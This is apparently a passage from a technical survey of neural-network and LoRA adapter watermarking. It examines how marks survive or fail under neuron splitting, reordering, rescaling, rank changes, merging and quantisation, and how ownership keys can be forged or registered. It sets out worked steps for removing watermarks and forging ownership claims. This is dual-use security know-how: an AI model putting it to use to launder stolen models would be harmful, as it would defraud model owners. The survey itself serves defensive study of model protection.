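When a neuron is split, each copy behaves like the original, so NeuronMap matches all the copies to the same neuron. Since each copy has only part of the original's outgoing weights, the verifier has to merge them before reading the watermark. Li and colleagues expected extra neurons not to confuse NeuronMap because they thought such neurons could not behave like the originals, which is not true of split neurons.

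### Taking out dummy neurons

Yan and colleagues published a way to do this in the paper that introduced the attack. Working from the first hidden layer to the last, the defender:

1. divides each neuron's incoming weights by their length and groups the neurons that then look identical
2. merges each group into one neuron, after multiplying each member's outgoing weights by its old length and adding them up
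3. deletes any neuron whose outgoing weights are now all zero

The defender has to clean the layers in order, starting with the first, because dummy neurons in one layer make the copies in the next layer look different. Those copies become proportional again only after the defender has cleaned the earlier layer.

In the toy example, suppose the attacker splits the neuron with incoming weights (3, 4) into two copies with outgoing weights -0.3 and 0.8. The marked layer becomes (-0.3, -0.2, 0.1, 0.8). Both copies have incoming weights of length 5, so merging them and rescaling the incoming weights to length 1 gives an outgoing weight of 5 × (-0.3 + 0.8) = 2.5. The other two neurons have incoming weights of lengths 1 and 3, so their outgoing weights become -0.2 and 0.3. The layer has its original shape and the network computes the same function, but the key columns now give 2.3 and 0.1, so the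 message is 1, 1 instead of 1, 0.

Yan and colleagues had the same trouble with real watermarks. Their algorithm removed all the dummy neurons, but all nine schemes still failed their own tests, with rescaled errors from 51.79% to 62.37%. These correspond to about 38% wrong bits for Lottery Verification and between 45% and 53% for the others. Yan and colleagues blame the lost scale of the weights. The algorithm also doesn't restore the order of the neurons if the attacker has shuffled them.

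They concluded that the watermark can be recovered only if the defender has the original watermarked model and can compare the two networks to recover the neurons' order and scale. They did not test this experimentally, but the alignment results support it.

Jiang and colleagues dispute the conclusion. Their system, CANON, feeds a small set of public or synthetic inputs to the suspect network and looks for neurons whose outputs are always zero, cancel out or are proportional to one another. It then expresses the old outputs as a matrix M times a shorter list of outputs, and multiplies the weights of every later layer that uses the old outputs by M. In the toy example, M adds the fourth weight to the first, which restores the layer to (0.5, -0.2, 0.1).

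CANON also handles networks in which several later layers use the same outputs. If two branches are added together, CANON changes the layout of both, even if the attacker altered only one. Jiang and colleagues report 100% recovery of the marks on modern convolutional networks, without the original model and with no loss of accuracy.

This goes well beyond the 2023 result for dummy neurons, but if the attacker shuffles the real neurons at random, their original order cannot be recovered from the suspect network alone. Every order computes the same function, and nothing in the network identifies the original. Jiang and colleagues also offer a check against the clean model that accepts differences in order and positive scale. After a thorough shuffle, a verifier whose key depends on order would still need the clean model or recorded outputs. CANON also does not carry its changes through attention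 layers or layer normalisation, so it does not yet cover most of a language model.

### Marks that do not depend on the arrangement

Another approach avoids the repair by reading something that rewriting cannot change. *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the choice of rewriting as the mark. For each block of the model, the owner prepares 256 rewritings and picks one according to a byte of the customer's identifier. To read the mark, the owner applies all 256 rewritings to the block's original weights and checks which result is closest to the suspect model's weights.

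Storing two bytes in each of the 32 layers of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model gives a 64-byte identifier. Inserting it takes a few seconds and requires no training, and it survived fine-tuning and 50% pruning intact. But Fernandez and colleagues concede that if a thief applies new rewritings, the owner would know only that the model is an unauthorised copy, not who leaked it.

The attention product QKᵀ is a better place for a mark, because the matrix P that an attacker can insert into Q and K cancels out:

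QP(K(P⁻¹)ᵀ)ᵀ = QPP⁻¹Kᵀ = QKᵀ

A query (1, 2) and a key vector (3, 1) have the product 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. Suppose an attacker multiplies the query by a matrix P with rows (2, 1) and (0, 1), and the key by the inverse transpose of P. The vectors become (2, 3) and (1, 1), and their product is still 2 + 3 = 5. An attacker cannot change these products without changing which words the model attends to.

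Guo and colleagues tie their mark for Llama 3, Phi-3 and Gemma to this product. The owner:

1. picks t words at random and uses their embeddings and the first layer's query and key matrices to compute a table A with t rows
2. picks 50 other rows of the embedding table, shuffles the entries of each with a secret permutation and treats the last t entries as unknowns
3. solves for the unknowns so that every row of A multiplied by the marked row gives zero
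4. divides the solved values by a scaling factor, such as 1,000, and writes them into the embedding table

Each marked row has t equations and t unknowns, so a linear solver can find the values without training the model. With t = 1, suppose A is the single row (2, 1, 4) and the shuffled embedding row is (0.3, 0.2, x). The equation 0.6 + 0.2 + 4x = 0 gives x = -0.2, which the owner divides by 1,000 and stores as -0.0002. The verifier multiplies the stored value by 1,000, recomputes the sum and checks that it is much closer to zero than with random permutations. Guo and colleagues also shuffle A until the equations are stable, because otherwise a small error in A could cause a large error in x.

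The published algorithm is unclear about how to compute A. As written, it computes one number for each of the t words, but the equations need a full row of numbers for each. If the missing step uses the product of the query and key matrices, P cancels out.

The marked rows still depend on the order of the embedding's dimensions, so the owner first restores that order by using cosine similarity to match columns to those of the original table. Each column has an entry for every word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, so a chance match is very unlikely. Multiplying the whole table by a constant does not affect the comparison.

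Guo and colleagues publish no measurements for reordering, scaling or invertible matrices. Their claim that the mark survives these attacks rests on the algebra, which is sound for the changes they consider.

The published scheme does not cover rotating the whole embedding. Llama models normalise each vector by dividing it by its root mean square size and multiplying each entry by a learned number. An attacker can move the learned numbers into the next weight matrices, as Fernandez and colleagues do when they rescale. The normalisation then only divides each vector by its root mean square size, which a rotation preserves. The attacker can therefore rotate the embeddings and adjust the other matrices to match without changing the model's outputs. Every column becomes a mixture of all the old ones, so matching columns one by one fails. An owner with the original table could solve for the rotation,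 but the scheme does not include this step.

### What identical outputs prove

If an attacker uses only exact rewritings, the copy's outputs are also evidence, because they match the original's on every input. Two independently trained networks would not match exactly, since training starts from random numbers and even two runs on the same data end with slightly different predictions. An owner can check by running both models on a few thousand inputs and comparing the results to many decimal places. If the suspect service returns probabilities, the owner may not need the weights for this test, and a match would be a strong reason to ask for them.

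The comparison needs a small tolerance because computers round numbers differently after the network is rewritten. Fernandez and colleagues measured a distortion of about 0.2% in generated text for each kind of rewriting alone and 1.77% for all of them combined.

Yan and colleagues showed that an obfuscation attack can leave a verifier who relies only on the key without evidence. But the attack does not change the model's outputs, and identical outputs are perfect evidence that one model is a copy of the other. They are not enough to tell which model came first, or whether both came from a third party. An owner can settle this with a watermark or a dated deposit of the original model. Identical outputs are also not enough to tell which customer leaked a model when all the customers' copies compute the same function.

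Rewriting the network leaves its outputs identical to the original's, which is evidence of copying. The thief can remove this evidence by fine-tuning the model a little, which changes its outputs. Fine-tuning alone usually leaves the watermark readable, so a careful thief would do both.

### Rewriting combined with fine-tuning

Li and colleagues tested this combination in 2021. The table gives the percentage of successful verifications on ResNet-18 after alignment. Without alignment, every figure was zero.

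| Attack | Uchida | Fan | Greedy Residuals | MTLSign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering | 95.5 | 95.1 | 98.0 | 98.6 |
| Fine-tuning and reordering | 90.3 | 75.2 | 87.4 | 87.9 |
| Pruning and reordering | 74.3 | 76.5 | 82.6 | 83.9 |

MTLSign trains a small extra network to read the mark from activations. The reported figures come from artificial inputs prepared on fine-tuned and pruned versions of the network as well as the original. With inputs prepared on the original alone, Uchida's mark survived fine-tuning and reordering in only 69.4% of cases.

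NeuronMap did much better in 2023. The attacker fine-tuned each network for 20 epochs, with or without pruning it first, and then reordered and rescaled it. After repair, the AUC was at least 0.98 for networks that were only fine-tuned and at least 0.94 for those that were also pruned. The AUC was almost the same without the reordering and rescaling, so fine-tuning and pruning caused nearly all the remaining damage.

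Li and colleagues always fine-tuned the network before rewriting it. They argue that a thief would not rewrite first because rescaled weights no longer suit the original training settings. This is a good reason not to rescale first, but reordering neurons does not affect training, so a thief can do it at any point.

De Sousa Trias and colleagues reordered the neurons in the second-to-last layer of nine networks and then altered the weights. They could always restore the original order completely after extra training of up to 10% of the original number of epochs, but heavy pruning sometimes prevented this. When they set 91% of the layer's weights to zero in YOLO-v5n, a small object detector, they could place only 66% of the neurons correctly, although the detector's error rose just from 48.7% to 50%. ResNet-50 was more typical, with 99% of the neurons placed correctly at the same level of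 pruning.

Research from 2025 and 2026 has moved towards language models, but less of it tests the combination. *Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Watermarking to Fine-tuning* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest in theory, for convolutional networks. It puts the mark in certain frequency components of each filter, which measure how the weights vary across it. If a layer's input is the same at every position, a training step adds the same amount to all the weights in one channel of a filter, so the differences between those weights, and therefore the chosen components, do not change. Real inputs vary, so the guarantee is only approximate, and it requires the input to contain only low frequencies.

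Tang and colleagues also prove that reordering the filters reorders the components in the same way, and that scaling a filter scales its components. The mark's content therefore survives both changes, but a verifier still has to find the right order.

Two other methods compare a suspect language model with the original instead of embedding a message. *SELF (2025)* builds a fingerprint from singular values and eigenvalues. Singular values do not change when someone reorders a matrix's rows or columns. *FNF (2026)* still detected the shared origin after reordering followed by rescaling. It also compares models of different shapes, such as SOLAR-10.7B and Mistral-7B, to catch people who restructure a model and reuse its weights. Unlike evidence from identical outputs, these methods also apply to copies that no longer behave identically, but neither kind of evidence can identify the owner.

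For marks embedded in language models, the best evidence is indirect. Fernandez and colleagues rewrote a LLaMA model, fine-tuned it for three epochs and could still identify every rewriting by comparison with the original. They chose among only 256 candidates for each block, whereas a thief can use any order. Matching by cosine similarity is not limited to a set of candidates, and fine-tuning would have to change the embedding columns drastically before this method matched the wrong ones. Guo and colleagues' mark would therefore probably be about as readable after reordering and fine-tuning as after fine-tuning alone, but they tested fine-tuning only on models that had not been reordered.

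## Rewriting a LoRA adapter

A thief who steals a whole network can reorder, rescale or split its neurons and adjust the neighbouring layers to compensate. The thief can change an adapter in fewer ways, because people who download it add it to a base model that someone else published. Each update therefore has to keep the base layer's inputs and outputs, in the same number and order. The obvious remaining changes are to the rank and to how the product B'A' is split into two matrices.

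### Dividing the product differently

No activation function sits between the two matrices, so an attacker can pick any invertible r × r matrix G and publish B'G and G⁻¹A'. The adapter works as before because

(B'G)(G⁻¹A') = B'A'

At rank 32, the attacker can choose the 1,024 entries of G for each adapted matrix. If B' and A' have full rank, every other pair of the same shape with the same product can be reached from them with some G.

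In the rank-2 example, the owner published

- B', with rows (1.2, -0.8), (1.6, 0.6), (1.2, -0.8)
- A', with rows (2, 2, 0), (0, 0, 1)

Suppose the attacker chooses G with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The new pair is

- B'G, with rows (1.2, 0.4), (1.6, 2.2), (1.2, 0.4)
- G⁻¹A', with rows (2, 2, -1), (0, 0, 1)

The product of the rewritten adapter's matrices still has rows (2.4, 2.4, -0.8), (3.2, 3.2, 0.6) and (2.4, 2.4, -0.8). SEAL's extraction formula uses only this product, so the owner recovers C exactly, with rows (2.4, -0.8) and (3.2, 0.6).

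A scheme that reads individual entries would fail. Suppose an owner had stored six bits in the signs of B', read row by row as 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0. The attack makes every entry positive, so the message becomes 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, with two bits wrong. The attacker could instead flip the signs of the second column of B' and the second row of A', which makes three of the six bits wrong. At rank 32, a random G mixes 32 columns at once and would leave such a message at chance level. Summing many entries with a secret key, as Uchida's scheme does, would not help if the key applies to B' or A', because G changes the entries in each sum.

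People who train networks to read adapters face the same problem. *Learning on LoRAs* (2024) studies models that take an adapter's two matrices as input, and calls a model GL-invariant if inserting any invertible matrix G and its inverse between them leaves the prediction unchanged. *W2T* (2026) proves that the singular value decomposition of the update does not depend on G, apart from sign flips and ties between equal singular values. A watermark designer could therefore compute a standard pair of matrices from the update and read the mark from that pair. But the owner would have to train the mark into the standard pair, and fine-tuning can easily rotate directions whose singular values are close together.

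An owner can also compare two adapters without using a watermark. *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* (Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera, 2026) measures the cosine similarity of whole updates, which G cannot change. Across seven image models, pairs of adapters from separate training runs on the same model and task had an average similarity of 0.424, and pairs for different models were close to 0. A refactored copy has a similarity of 1 with the original, so this test would catch it.

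The test is weaker once a thief mixes adapters. Kawamoto and colleagues added up two, four or seven adapters, cut each sum to rank 16 and looked for one registered adapter in it. They could always tell when that adapter had been left out. When an independent adapter for the same model and task took its place, their best method detected only 52% of the sums that did contain the registered one, at a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms. A secret matrix might be easier to detect, since an independent adapter should not contain it, but they did not test watermarked adapters.

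### Changing the rank

An attacker can raise the adapter's rank without changing the product. In the example, they could duplicate the second column of B' and replace the second row of A' with two rows, equal to 0.3 and 0.7 times the original. B' then has three columns and A' three rows, so a key made for a 3 × 2 matrix no longer fits. This is analogous to splitting a neuron, and it does not affect SEAL's extraction.

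Lowering the rank usually changes the adapter. If the product of its two matrices has rank 32, no pair of matrices with inner dimension 31 can reproduce it. The attacker has to approximate it, typically by dropping the smallest singular values. This is a mild removal attack that needs no data, training or knowledge of the watermarking scheme.

In the toy layer, cutting the rank from 2 to 1 keeps 97% of the update's squared size. The owner then extracts a matrix with rows (2.43, -0.22) and (3.16, -0.29). The first column of C is nearly right, but the second is lost, and its 0.6 entry comes out as -0.29.

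Such a cut also defeats SEAL's check for third parties, which requires BCA to equal the suspect's B'A'. Dropping one direction out of 32 breaks the equality. Even an exact refactoring leaves small rounding differences, so the verifier needs some tolerance.

### SEAL's obfuscation experiment

In their one obfuscation experiment, Oh and colleagues used singular value decomposition to reduce a rank-32 adapter for Gemma-2B to rank 31, then to lower ranks, down to rank 1. They report that accuracy on the commonsense questions stayed the same and that C remained detectable. They introduce the attack as a change of rank that preserves the adapter's function, but the changes they tested preserve it only approximately.

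The result at rank 1 is hard to reconcile with their argument that SEAL spreads an update evenly over many directions. If the 32 singular values of a matrix were equal, keeping one would leave about 3% of the update's squared size, and accuracy should have dropped. One explanation is that a single direction per matrix accounts for most of the update's effect, in which case the update is not evenly spread, at least on this model. A rank-1 adapter is also less restrictive than it sounds, because it still changes five matrices in each of Gemma-2B's 18 layers.

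The benchmark may also be easy to satisfy. In the fine-tuning tests, a further epoch on instruction data cut one adapter's commonsense accuracy to 0.24%. Guessing would score about 35% on these multiple-choice tests, so the model had probably stopped answering in the format the scoring expects. If much of what the adapter learns is that format, a small remnant of the update might keep the score up. Testing Gemma-2B without an adapter, and with only the adapter's strongest direction removed, would help separate the explanations.

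In the same paper's rank test, a SEAL adapter trained on Gemma-2B scored 73.76 at rank 4 and 77.57 at rank 32. If accuracy really held, a single direction taken from a rank-32 adapter did better than four directions trained from the start. That is possible, since training at a higher rank can find a better solution, but a result on a second model would make it more convincing.

Kawamoto and colleagues provide a useful comparison, although their adapters are for image classification and carry no watermark. They summed seven rank-16 adapters, one for each of seven models, and reduced the sum to lower ranks. The models scored 59.85% without adapters.

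| Rank kept | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| full sum, at most 112 | 90.06 |
| 64 | 90.04 |
| 32 | 89.95 |
| 16 | 89.55 |
| 8 | 88.27 |
| 4 | 82.66 |
| 1 | 67.64 |

At rank 1, the sum of the seven adapters lost about three quarters of the gain, but a single direction had to represent all seven. At rank 8, with roughly one direction per adapter, the sum kept 94% of the gain. So one direction is plausibly nearly enough for a single adapter, which again suggests that trained updates are concentrated.

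Detection at rank 1 is weaker evidence than it seems. The matrix the owner extracts from a rank-1 update also has rank 1, and the best rank-1 approximation of a random 32 × 32 matrix captures only about 11% of its squared Frobenius norm, so the correlation with C can hardly exceed 0.34. Because the Gemma adapter's secret matrices have 92,160 entries, a correlation of about 0.01 would pass a plain correlation test, so the mark can count as detected even when the extracted copy is mostly noise.

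### Merging the adapter into the base model

A thief can add the update to the base weights and publish only the result:

W' = W + B'A'

*Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) explains that the merged model has the same dimensions as the base model and runs at the same speed. Merging leaves no separate B' or A' to inspect. Oh and colleagues did not test this case, so the analysis below is arithmetic, not a published result.

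Suppose the toy layer's base matrix W has 10 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The merged layer, W + B'A', has rows (12.4, 2.4, -0.8), (3.2, 13.2, 0.6) and (2.4, 2.4, 9.2). The owner downloads the public base model and subtracts W to recover B'A'. Extraction then works as before.

In practice, weights are rounded when the thief saves them, so the subtraction returns the update plus rounding errors. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, those errors spread over about 17 million entries, while a rank-32 update lies entirely in the 32 × 32 combinations of directions that B and A use. Measured along those directions, the update is typically 128 times as large as one of its typical entries, while the rounding errors are no larger than before. If a typical entry of the update is a tenth of a rounding step, the update is about 13 steps along those directions and the rounding errors are about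 0.3. Weak directions of B or A would be recovered less accurately.

This matters most when the thief quantises the merged model to 4 bits, because a 4-bit step is 16 times as large as an 8-bit one. In a worked example in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), weights had to move by 12.5 to change their 4-bit value but only by 0.78 to change their 8-bit value. The paper is about unlearning, which means training a model to forget particular texts. This training moved the weights so little that 4-bit rounding mostly undid it.

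Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, found that LoRA adapters merged into Llama-2-7B before rounding held up better than changes made by training all the weights. In their best case, the 4-bit model scored 58.10 on knowledge it was supposed to keep, against 50.17 with the other method. They attribute the advantage partly to higher learning rates (0.0001 or more), which make the changes large enough to survive. SEAL's usual rate was 0.00002, but C also affects the size of its updates, so the rates are hard to compare.

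These papers measured behaviour, but the mark could still be readable after the stolen update stops affecting the model, because the owner's key adds up a faint change over millions of weights. A thief gains nothing from an update that has no effect. The owner can reduce the noise further by rounding the public base model in the same way before subtracting it. *AuthenLoRA* (2025) tested a marked adapter under 4-bit rounding, but its scheme reads the mark from generated images, so the result is weak evidence about SEAL.

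### Reordering the merged model

Merging also lets the thief use the rewrites available for a whole network, such as reordering neurons. Suppose the thief swaps the first two neurons of the merged toy layer and rearranges the next layer to match. Subtracting W then leaves rows (-6.8, 13.2, 0.6), (12.4, -7.6, -0.8) and (2.4, 2.4, -0.8). The owner extracts (2.8, -0.1) and (2.4, -0.8) instead of (2.4, -0.8) and (3.2, 0.6).

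The difference also has rank 3 instead of 2. *Origin Tracer* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes this effect for language models. Subtracting the base from a merged model leaves a low-rank matrix, but after someone reorders the merged model, the rank is far higher. Comparing weights then no longer shows where the model came from.

The owner should be able to repair this by aligning the layer with the public base model, as for whole networks. The first row of the rewritten toy layer, (3.2, 13.2, 0.6), has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the second row of W and 0.24 with the first, so the owner can tell that it belongs second. Adapters usually change a layer much less than in this example, which makes matching easier. The owner can do better by matching against their own merged copy, and can then also see how much the thief rescaled each neuron. If the thief has mixed the dimensions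 of an attention head, the owner can solve for the mixing matrix, because a head in LLaMA-2-7B gives 32 times as many equations as unknowns. Nobody has published a test of any of this on SEAL.

Liang and colleagues avoid alignment by looking at what each layer computes. They feed a layer one token at a time, which reduces the attention block to a normalisation and two matrix multiplications. They then work backwards through the feed-forward block by gradient descent to recover the attention block's output, and subtract the base model's output for the same token. The rank of these differences over many tokens gives the adapter's rank. They tested the method on 31 open models. They assume that the adapter left the feed-forward block unchanged, but Oh and colleagues adapted two matrices there in their commonsense experiments. The method identifies the base model, not the adapter's owner.

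### Rewriting the base model through the adapter

A thief may be able to reorder or rescale neurons without merging anything, though this is also an inference that no published test has checked. Doubling one row of W + B'A' adds a copy of that row to the update. This change has rank 1, so the thief can store it in the adapter as one more column of B' and one more row of A'. A similar addition to the next layer's adapter halves the matching column there. In the feed-forward block of a LLaMA model, the outputs stay the same because the block multiplies two vectors entry by entry and SEAL adapts the matrices before and after that multiplication.

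Unlike refactoring, rescaling a neuron changes the product of the adapter's two matrices. Doubling the first row of the adapted toy layer changes the first row of the update from (2.4, 2.4, -0.8) to (14.8, 4.8, -1.6), so the owner extracts 6.1 instead of 2.4 for the top left entry of C. A larger factor would cause a larger error, and each rescaled neuron adds only one to the rank of two adapters. An owner who checks only B'A' could therefore miss a copy that behaves exactly like the original. To fix this, the owner can add the public base model to the suspect adapter, align and rescale the neurons, and subtract the base again.

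## Forging a key for a watermark that was never embedded

A thief who cannot erase a watermark can still dispute it with an ambiguity attack. The thief leaves the weights unchanged and searches for a key that extracts a message of the thief's choice from them.

### Flipping the columns of a key

Against Uchida's scheme, the search takes almost no work. The toy layer has weights (0.5, -0.2, 0.1), and the key columns (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) give 0.3 and -0.1, so the message is 1, 0. Suppose a forger who had no part in training the layer wants the message 0, 1. Multiplying a column by -1 changes the sign of its product and flips its bit:

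- Column (-1, -1, 0) gives -0.3, so the bit is 0.
- Column (0, -1, -1) gives 0.1, so the bit is 1.

For the 256-bit mark in Uchida and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier, the forger would draw 256 random columns of 576 numbers, multiply the averaged weights by each column, and flip the sign of the columns that give the wrong bit, which is about half of them. If the message is also random, the resulting key has the same distribution as an honest random key, so nobody can detect the forgery from the key alone.

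In *FedSOV*, Yang, Gu and colleagues (2023) prove the general result for a similar scheme used in federated learning, where many parties train one model without sharing their data. Each bit constrains only one column of the key, so the forger can choose each column separately, with 576 free numbers to satisfy one condition. The owner has a harder job, because the same 576 weights have to satisfy all 256 conditions at once.

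A key made by flipping columns leaves one trace, because some of its products will be close to zero, while training pushes the owner's well away from it. But the forger can draw extra columns and keep those with large products, or improve the key by gradient descent. In 2019, Fan and colleagues used gradient descent, freezing the weights of a marked classifier and adjusting the key to reduce the loss that the owner had reduced by adjusting the weights. This used no training data and took about 50 seconds, or 2.5% of the time needed to train the classifier. All 256 bits of the forged mark read correctly, and they still did after the researchers fine-tuned the whole network on CIFAR-100 or on Caltech-101, a collection of photographs in 101 categories.

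Fan and colleagues also prove that forgery is always possible when the model's performance does not depend on the key. Their proof is the attack, which does not change the model.

Activation-based schemes have the same weakness if the claimant can choose which activations to read. In *MeMark*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) mark spiking neural networks, whose neurons build up a charge over several time steps and fire when it reaches a threshold. Each bit of the mark depends on whether a secret neuron has reached its threshold at a secret time step, after the network receives a secret input. They tried to fit a 32-bit key to a network that carried no mark. A random key matched 13 bits, and optimising only the secret input raised this to 18. When they also chose the neurons, time steps and bits, all 32 matched, because they could pick states that the network already had. The fitted key also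 beat the genuine ones on a finer score of how far each neuron is from its threshold, so a high score is no evidence that a mark is genuine.

### Making the message a hash of the key

NeuralMark requires the message to be a hash of the key, so a forger cannot choose the message freely. A hash function turns any input into a fixed number of random-looking bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a given output.

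Flipping a column no longer works, because any change to the key changes about half the bits of its hash. A forger who corrects one bit of the toy layer's message gets a new message and has to start again. Gradient descent also fails, because even a tiny change to the key scrambles the message, so small steps don't bring the reading gradually closer to it. The forger could instead choose a message first and fit a key to it, but that key would almost certainly hash to something else, so the only option left is guessing.

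Yao and colleagues tested forged marks on ResNet-18. The table gives the share of bits read correctly, in percent:

| Scheme | What the forger did | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida | fitted a key to a random message | 100 | 100 |
| VoteMark | fitted a key to a random message | 100 | 100 |
| GreedyMark | tried 10 random marks | 50.70 | 52.85 |
| NeuralMark | tried 10 random marks | 48.56 | 49.41 |

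The last two rows match what chance predicts, but they are weak evidence because random guesses would also have scored about 50% against Uchida's scheme. Yao and colleagues did not search for a better key for NeuralMark, since they expected gradients to be useless. The case for NeuralMark therefore depends on the strength of the hash function and on a count of the guesses a forger would need. GreedyMark has no key for a forger to fit.

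### How many guesses a forger needs

If the hash function's output is uniformly random, each bit of a forger's message has a probability of 1/2 of matching the bit that the verifier reads from the weights. For a message of n bits, the chance of at least m matches is

P = [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + ... + C(n, n - m)] / 2^n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i bits are wrong.

For NeuralMark's threshold of 226 matching bits out of 256, the largest term, C(256, 30), is about 2^129.7. The terms for fewer errors add another 15%, so P is about 2^-126, as stated in the first section. Yao and colleagues' bound of 2^-128 would hold if the verifier required 227 matches, which gives about 2^-129.

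Each guess has a 2^-126 chance of passing, but a forger can make many. A computer that tested a trillion keys a second for ten billion years would make about 3 × 10^29 guesses and still have less than one chance in 100 million of finding a key that passes.

Yang and colleagues tolerate fewer errors because they also consider a forger who slightly damages the mark. If the verifier accepts e wrong bits, the forger can flip e bits of the owner's message in the reading, and then needs a message within e bits of the result. The forged message can differ from the owner's in up to 2e bits. For a 256-bit mark and a target of 2^-128, their formula allows 15 errors instead of 30, which requires a detection rate of 94.1%. For the 2,048-bit marks in their experiments, the required rate is 82.1%.

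### Whose key is it?

Hashing the key alone does not connect it to a person, so once the owner reveals the key in a dispute, anyone who saw it can present it as their own. Yao and colleagues let the owner add a name or other text to the key before hashing it, though they left this out of their experiments. *SSL-WM* (2022), a black-box scheme for image encoders, likewise hashes the owner's identity together with a secret key.

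A digital signature ties the watermark more strongly to its owner. The owner signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. In *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), the owner signs a known text and derives the mark by hashing the signature. An authority checks the signature, derives the mark again and looks for it in the model.

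Yang and colleagues hash the public keys of everyone who helped to train the model and embed the result using a fixed, public matrix, so a forger cannot make a key by flipping the matrix's columns. In a dispute, the claimant signs a random message from the verifier, which proves that they have the private key without revealing it. But the matrix and the marked layer are public, so a thief knows which weights to attack.

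### Two marks that both pass

Even with hashing, a thief can train a second mark into the stolen copy, and if the thief hashes its key too, this mark is as valid as the owner's. In Yao and colleagues' overwriting tests, the verifier could always read the attacker's mark perfectly, even where the owner's also survived. Riaño and colleagues added a second mark to a small spiking network and to a spiking language model with 215 million parameters, and in both the first mark could be read exactly as before.

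*SSL-WM* relies on the same argument as Yao and colleagues, that only the owner can produce a copy with one mark alone. The verifier asks each party for a copy and tries both keys on both copies:

| | Owner's key | Thief's key |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's copy | passes | fails |
| Thief's copy | passes | passes |

The thief's copy contains the owner's mark but the owner's copy does not contain the thief's, which shows that the thief started from the owner's model and not the other way around.

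The argument is sound as long as the table looks like this, but a thief can change the table. The easiest way is to damage the owner's mark and then fit a key without a hash. After the owner's training, the toy layer had weights (0.54, -0.10, 0.15), and the owner's columns gave 1, 1. The thief's overwriting changed the weights to (0.14, -0.10, -0.25), and the owner's columns then gave 1, 0. If the thief now picks the columns (1, 0, 0) and (0, -1, 0), they give 0.14 and 0.10 on the altered weights, so the message is 1, 1. On the owner's weights they give 0.54 and 0.10, which is also 1, 1. The owner's copy now carries both marks and the thief's copy carries only the thief's, so the verifier would award the model to the thief.

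With a hashed mark, the thief has to train a second mark into the stolen model, and the thief's key then recovers that mark from the owner's copy only at chance accuracy. If the thief also removed the owner's mark, each party would have a copy with only their own mark, and the ownership dispute would be tied, which is better for the thief than losing it.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) tested removal followed by forgery on black-box marks. The attacker first weakened the owner's trigger set, then altered images until the weakened model gave the answers the attacker had chosen. On 23 of 55 models, the attacker's images produced the intended answers at least 20 percentage points more often than the owner's did. The argument for a single mark would have failed on those models. White-box marks are usually harder to remove, but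 in the overwriting tests a thief could destroy the Uchida, GreedyMark and VoteMark marks with a small loss of accuracy.

Obfuscation can also produce a tie. A thief can reorder the stolen copy's neurons so that the owner's key fails, then train in a new mark. In Riaño and colleagues' language model, reordering the channels left an average of 32.6 of 64 bits matching, and none of the owner's 20 keys passed. Aligning the channels with the original brought the average back to 59.4, and all 20 passed. The verifier therefore has to undo any obfuscation before filling in the table.

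An insider who copied the model before the owner marked it can also produce a version that carries only the insider's mark. No test of the two copies would then show who trained the model, so the owner needs evidence from outside the weights.

### Registering the key before release

A forger needs the model's weights to fit a key, so a fitted key must come after the model. A second watermark must also come after the first. Both attacks fail if the owner can prove that their key existed before anyone else had the model. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* that a forger cannot obtain an earlier time stamp than an owner who registered the model before releasing it.

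The usual tool is a commitment, a hash that fixes some data without revealing it. Riaño and colleagues commit to four things at once:

- the watermark key
- the owner's identity
- an identifier for the release
- a hash of the marked model file

The owner sends the commitment to an outside time-stamping service before publishing the model. In a dispute, the owner reveals the four items, and the verifier hashes them again, checks the date and tries the key on the suspect model. The key must contain at least 128 bits of randomness, since otherwise someone could guess it and check the guess against the published hash.

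*DAWN* (2019) marks the answers a model gives to its users so that a copy trained on those answers carries the mark. If claims compete, the model whose commitment came first counts as the original. A mark counts only if its owner published the commitment to the mark after the commitment to the model.

*Regulating Ownership Verification for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Wang and Liew, 2021) compares two ways of running such a register. In the centralised version, a notary gives the owner a key that contains a time stamp, and later checks suspect models. This is simple, but only people who trust the notary will accept the result, and an attacker who compromises the notary or takes it offline affects every owner. In the decentralised version, the owner broadcasts a signed message with the time and hashes of the key, the reading procedure and a description of the model. Members of a network later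 test the suspect model and vote.

The decentralised version has to reveal the key to many strangers, who must each download the whole model if the mark is white-box. One of them could then train a stolen copy until that key fails. Li and colleagues call this a spoil attack and say that nearly all existing schemes are vulnerable to it. They suggest embedding several marks and revealing one per dispute, which works only if destroying one mark leaves the others intact. Riaño and colleagues' tests of partly leaked keys suggest that this is possible. An attacker given the secret input and a quarter, half or three quarters of the secret positions flipped every exposed bit, but every hidden bit could still be read correctly.

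Registration proves when a key existed, not who trained the model, so a thief who steals an unreleased model can register it first. A claimant can also register a huge number of keys and wait for one to match somebody else's model. Riaño and colleagues accept a claim when at least 51 of 64 bits match, and none of their 30,000 random keys passed. If the bits of each key are random, a key has about a one in a million chance of passing on a given model, so someone who registered a million keys could expect about one to pass. A fee for each registration would discourage this, and a 256-bit mark with NeuralMark's threshold would make it pointless.

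Few owners have used registration. In 2023, Liu and colleagues knew of no model with a time stamp, and most of the schemes they reviewed did not require one.

### Claims against models that nobody stole

Liu and colleagues also found an attack that works even when everyone registers. The dishonest party here is the claimant, and the victim is someone who trained a model independently. Against trigger-set schemes, the claimant

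1. trains a model, and several helper models, on data similar to what the victim will use
2. alters ordinary images slightly until these models give a chosen wrong answer
3. registers the model and the altered images, with a time stamp
4. waits for someone else to release a model for the same task, and claims it

The claim can succeed because altered images that fool one classifier often fool others trained for the same task. The claimant never needs to see the victim's model, so the earlier time stamp is real.

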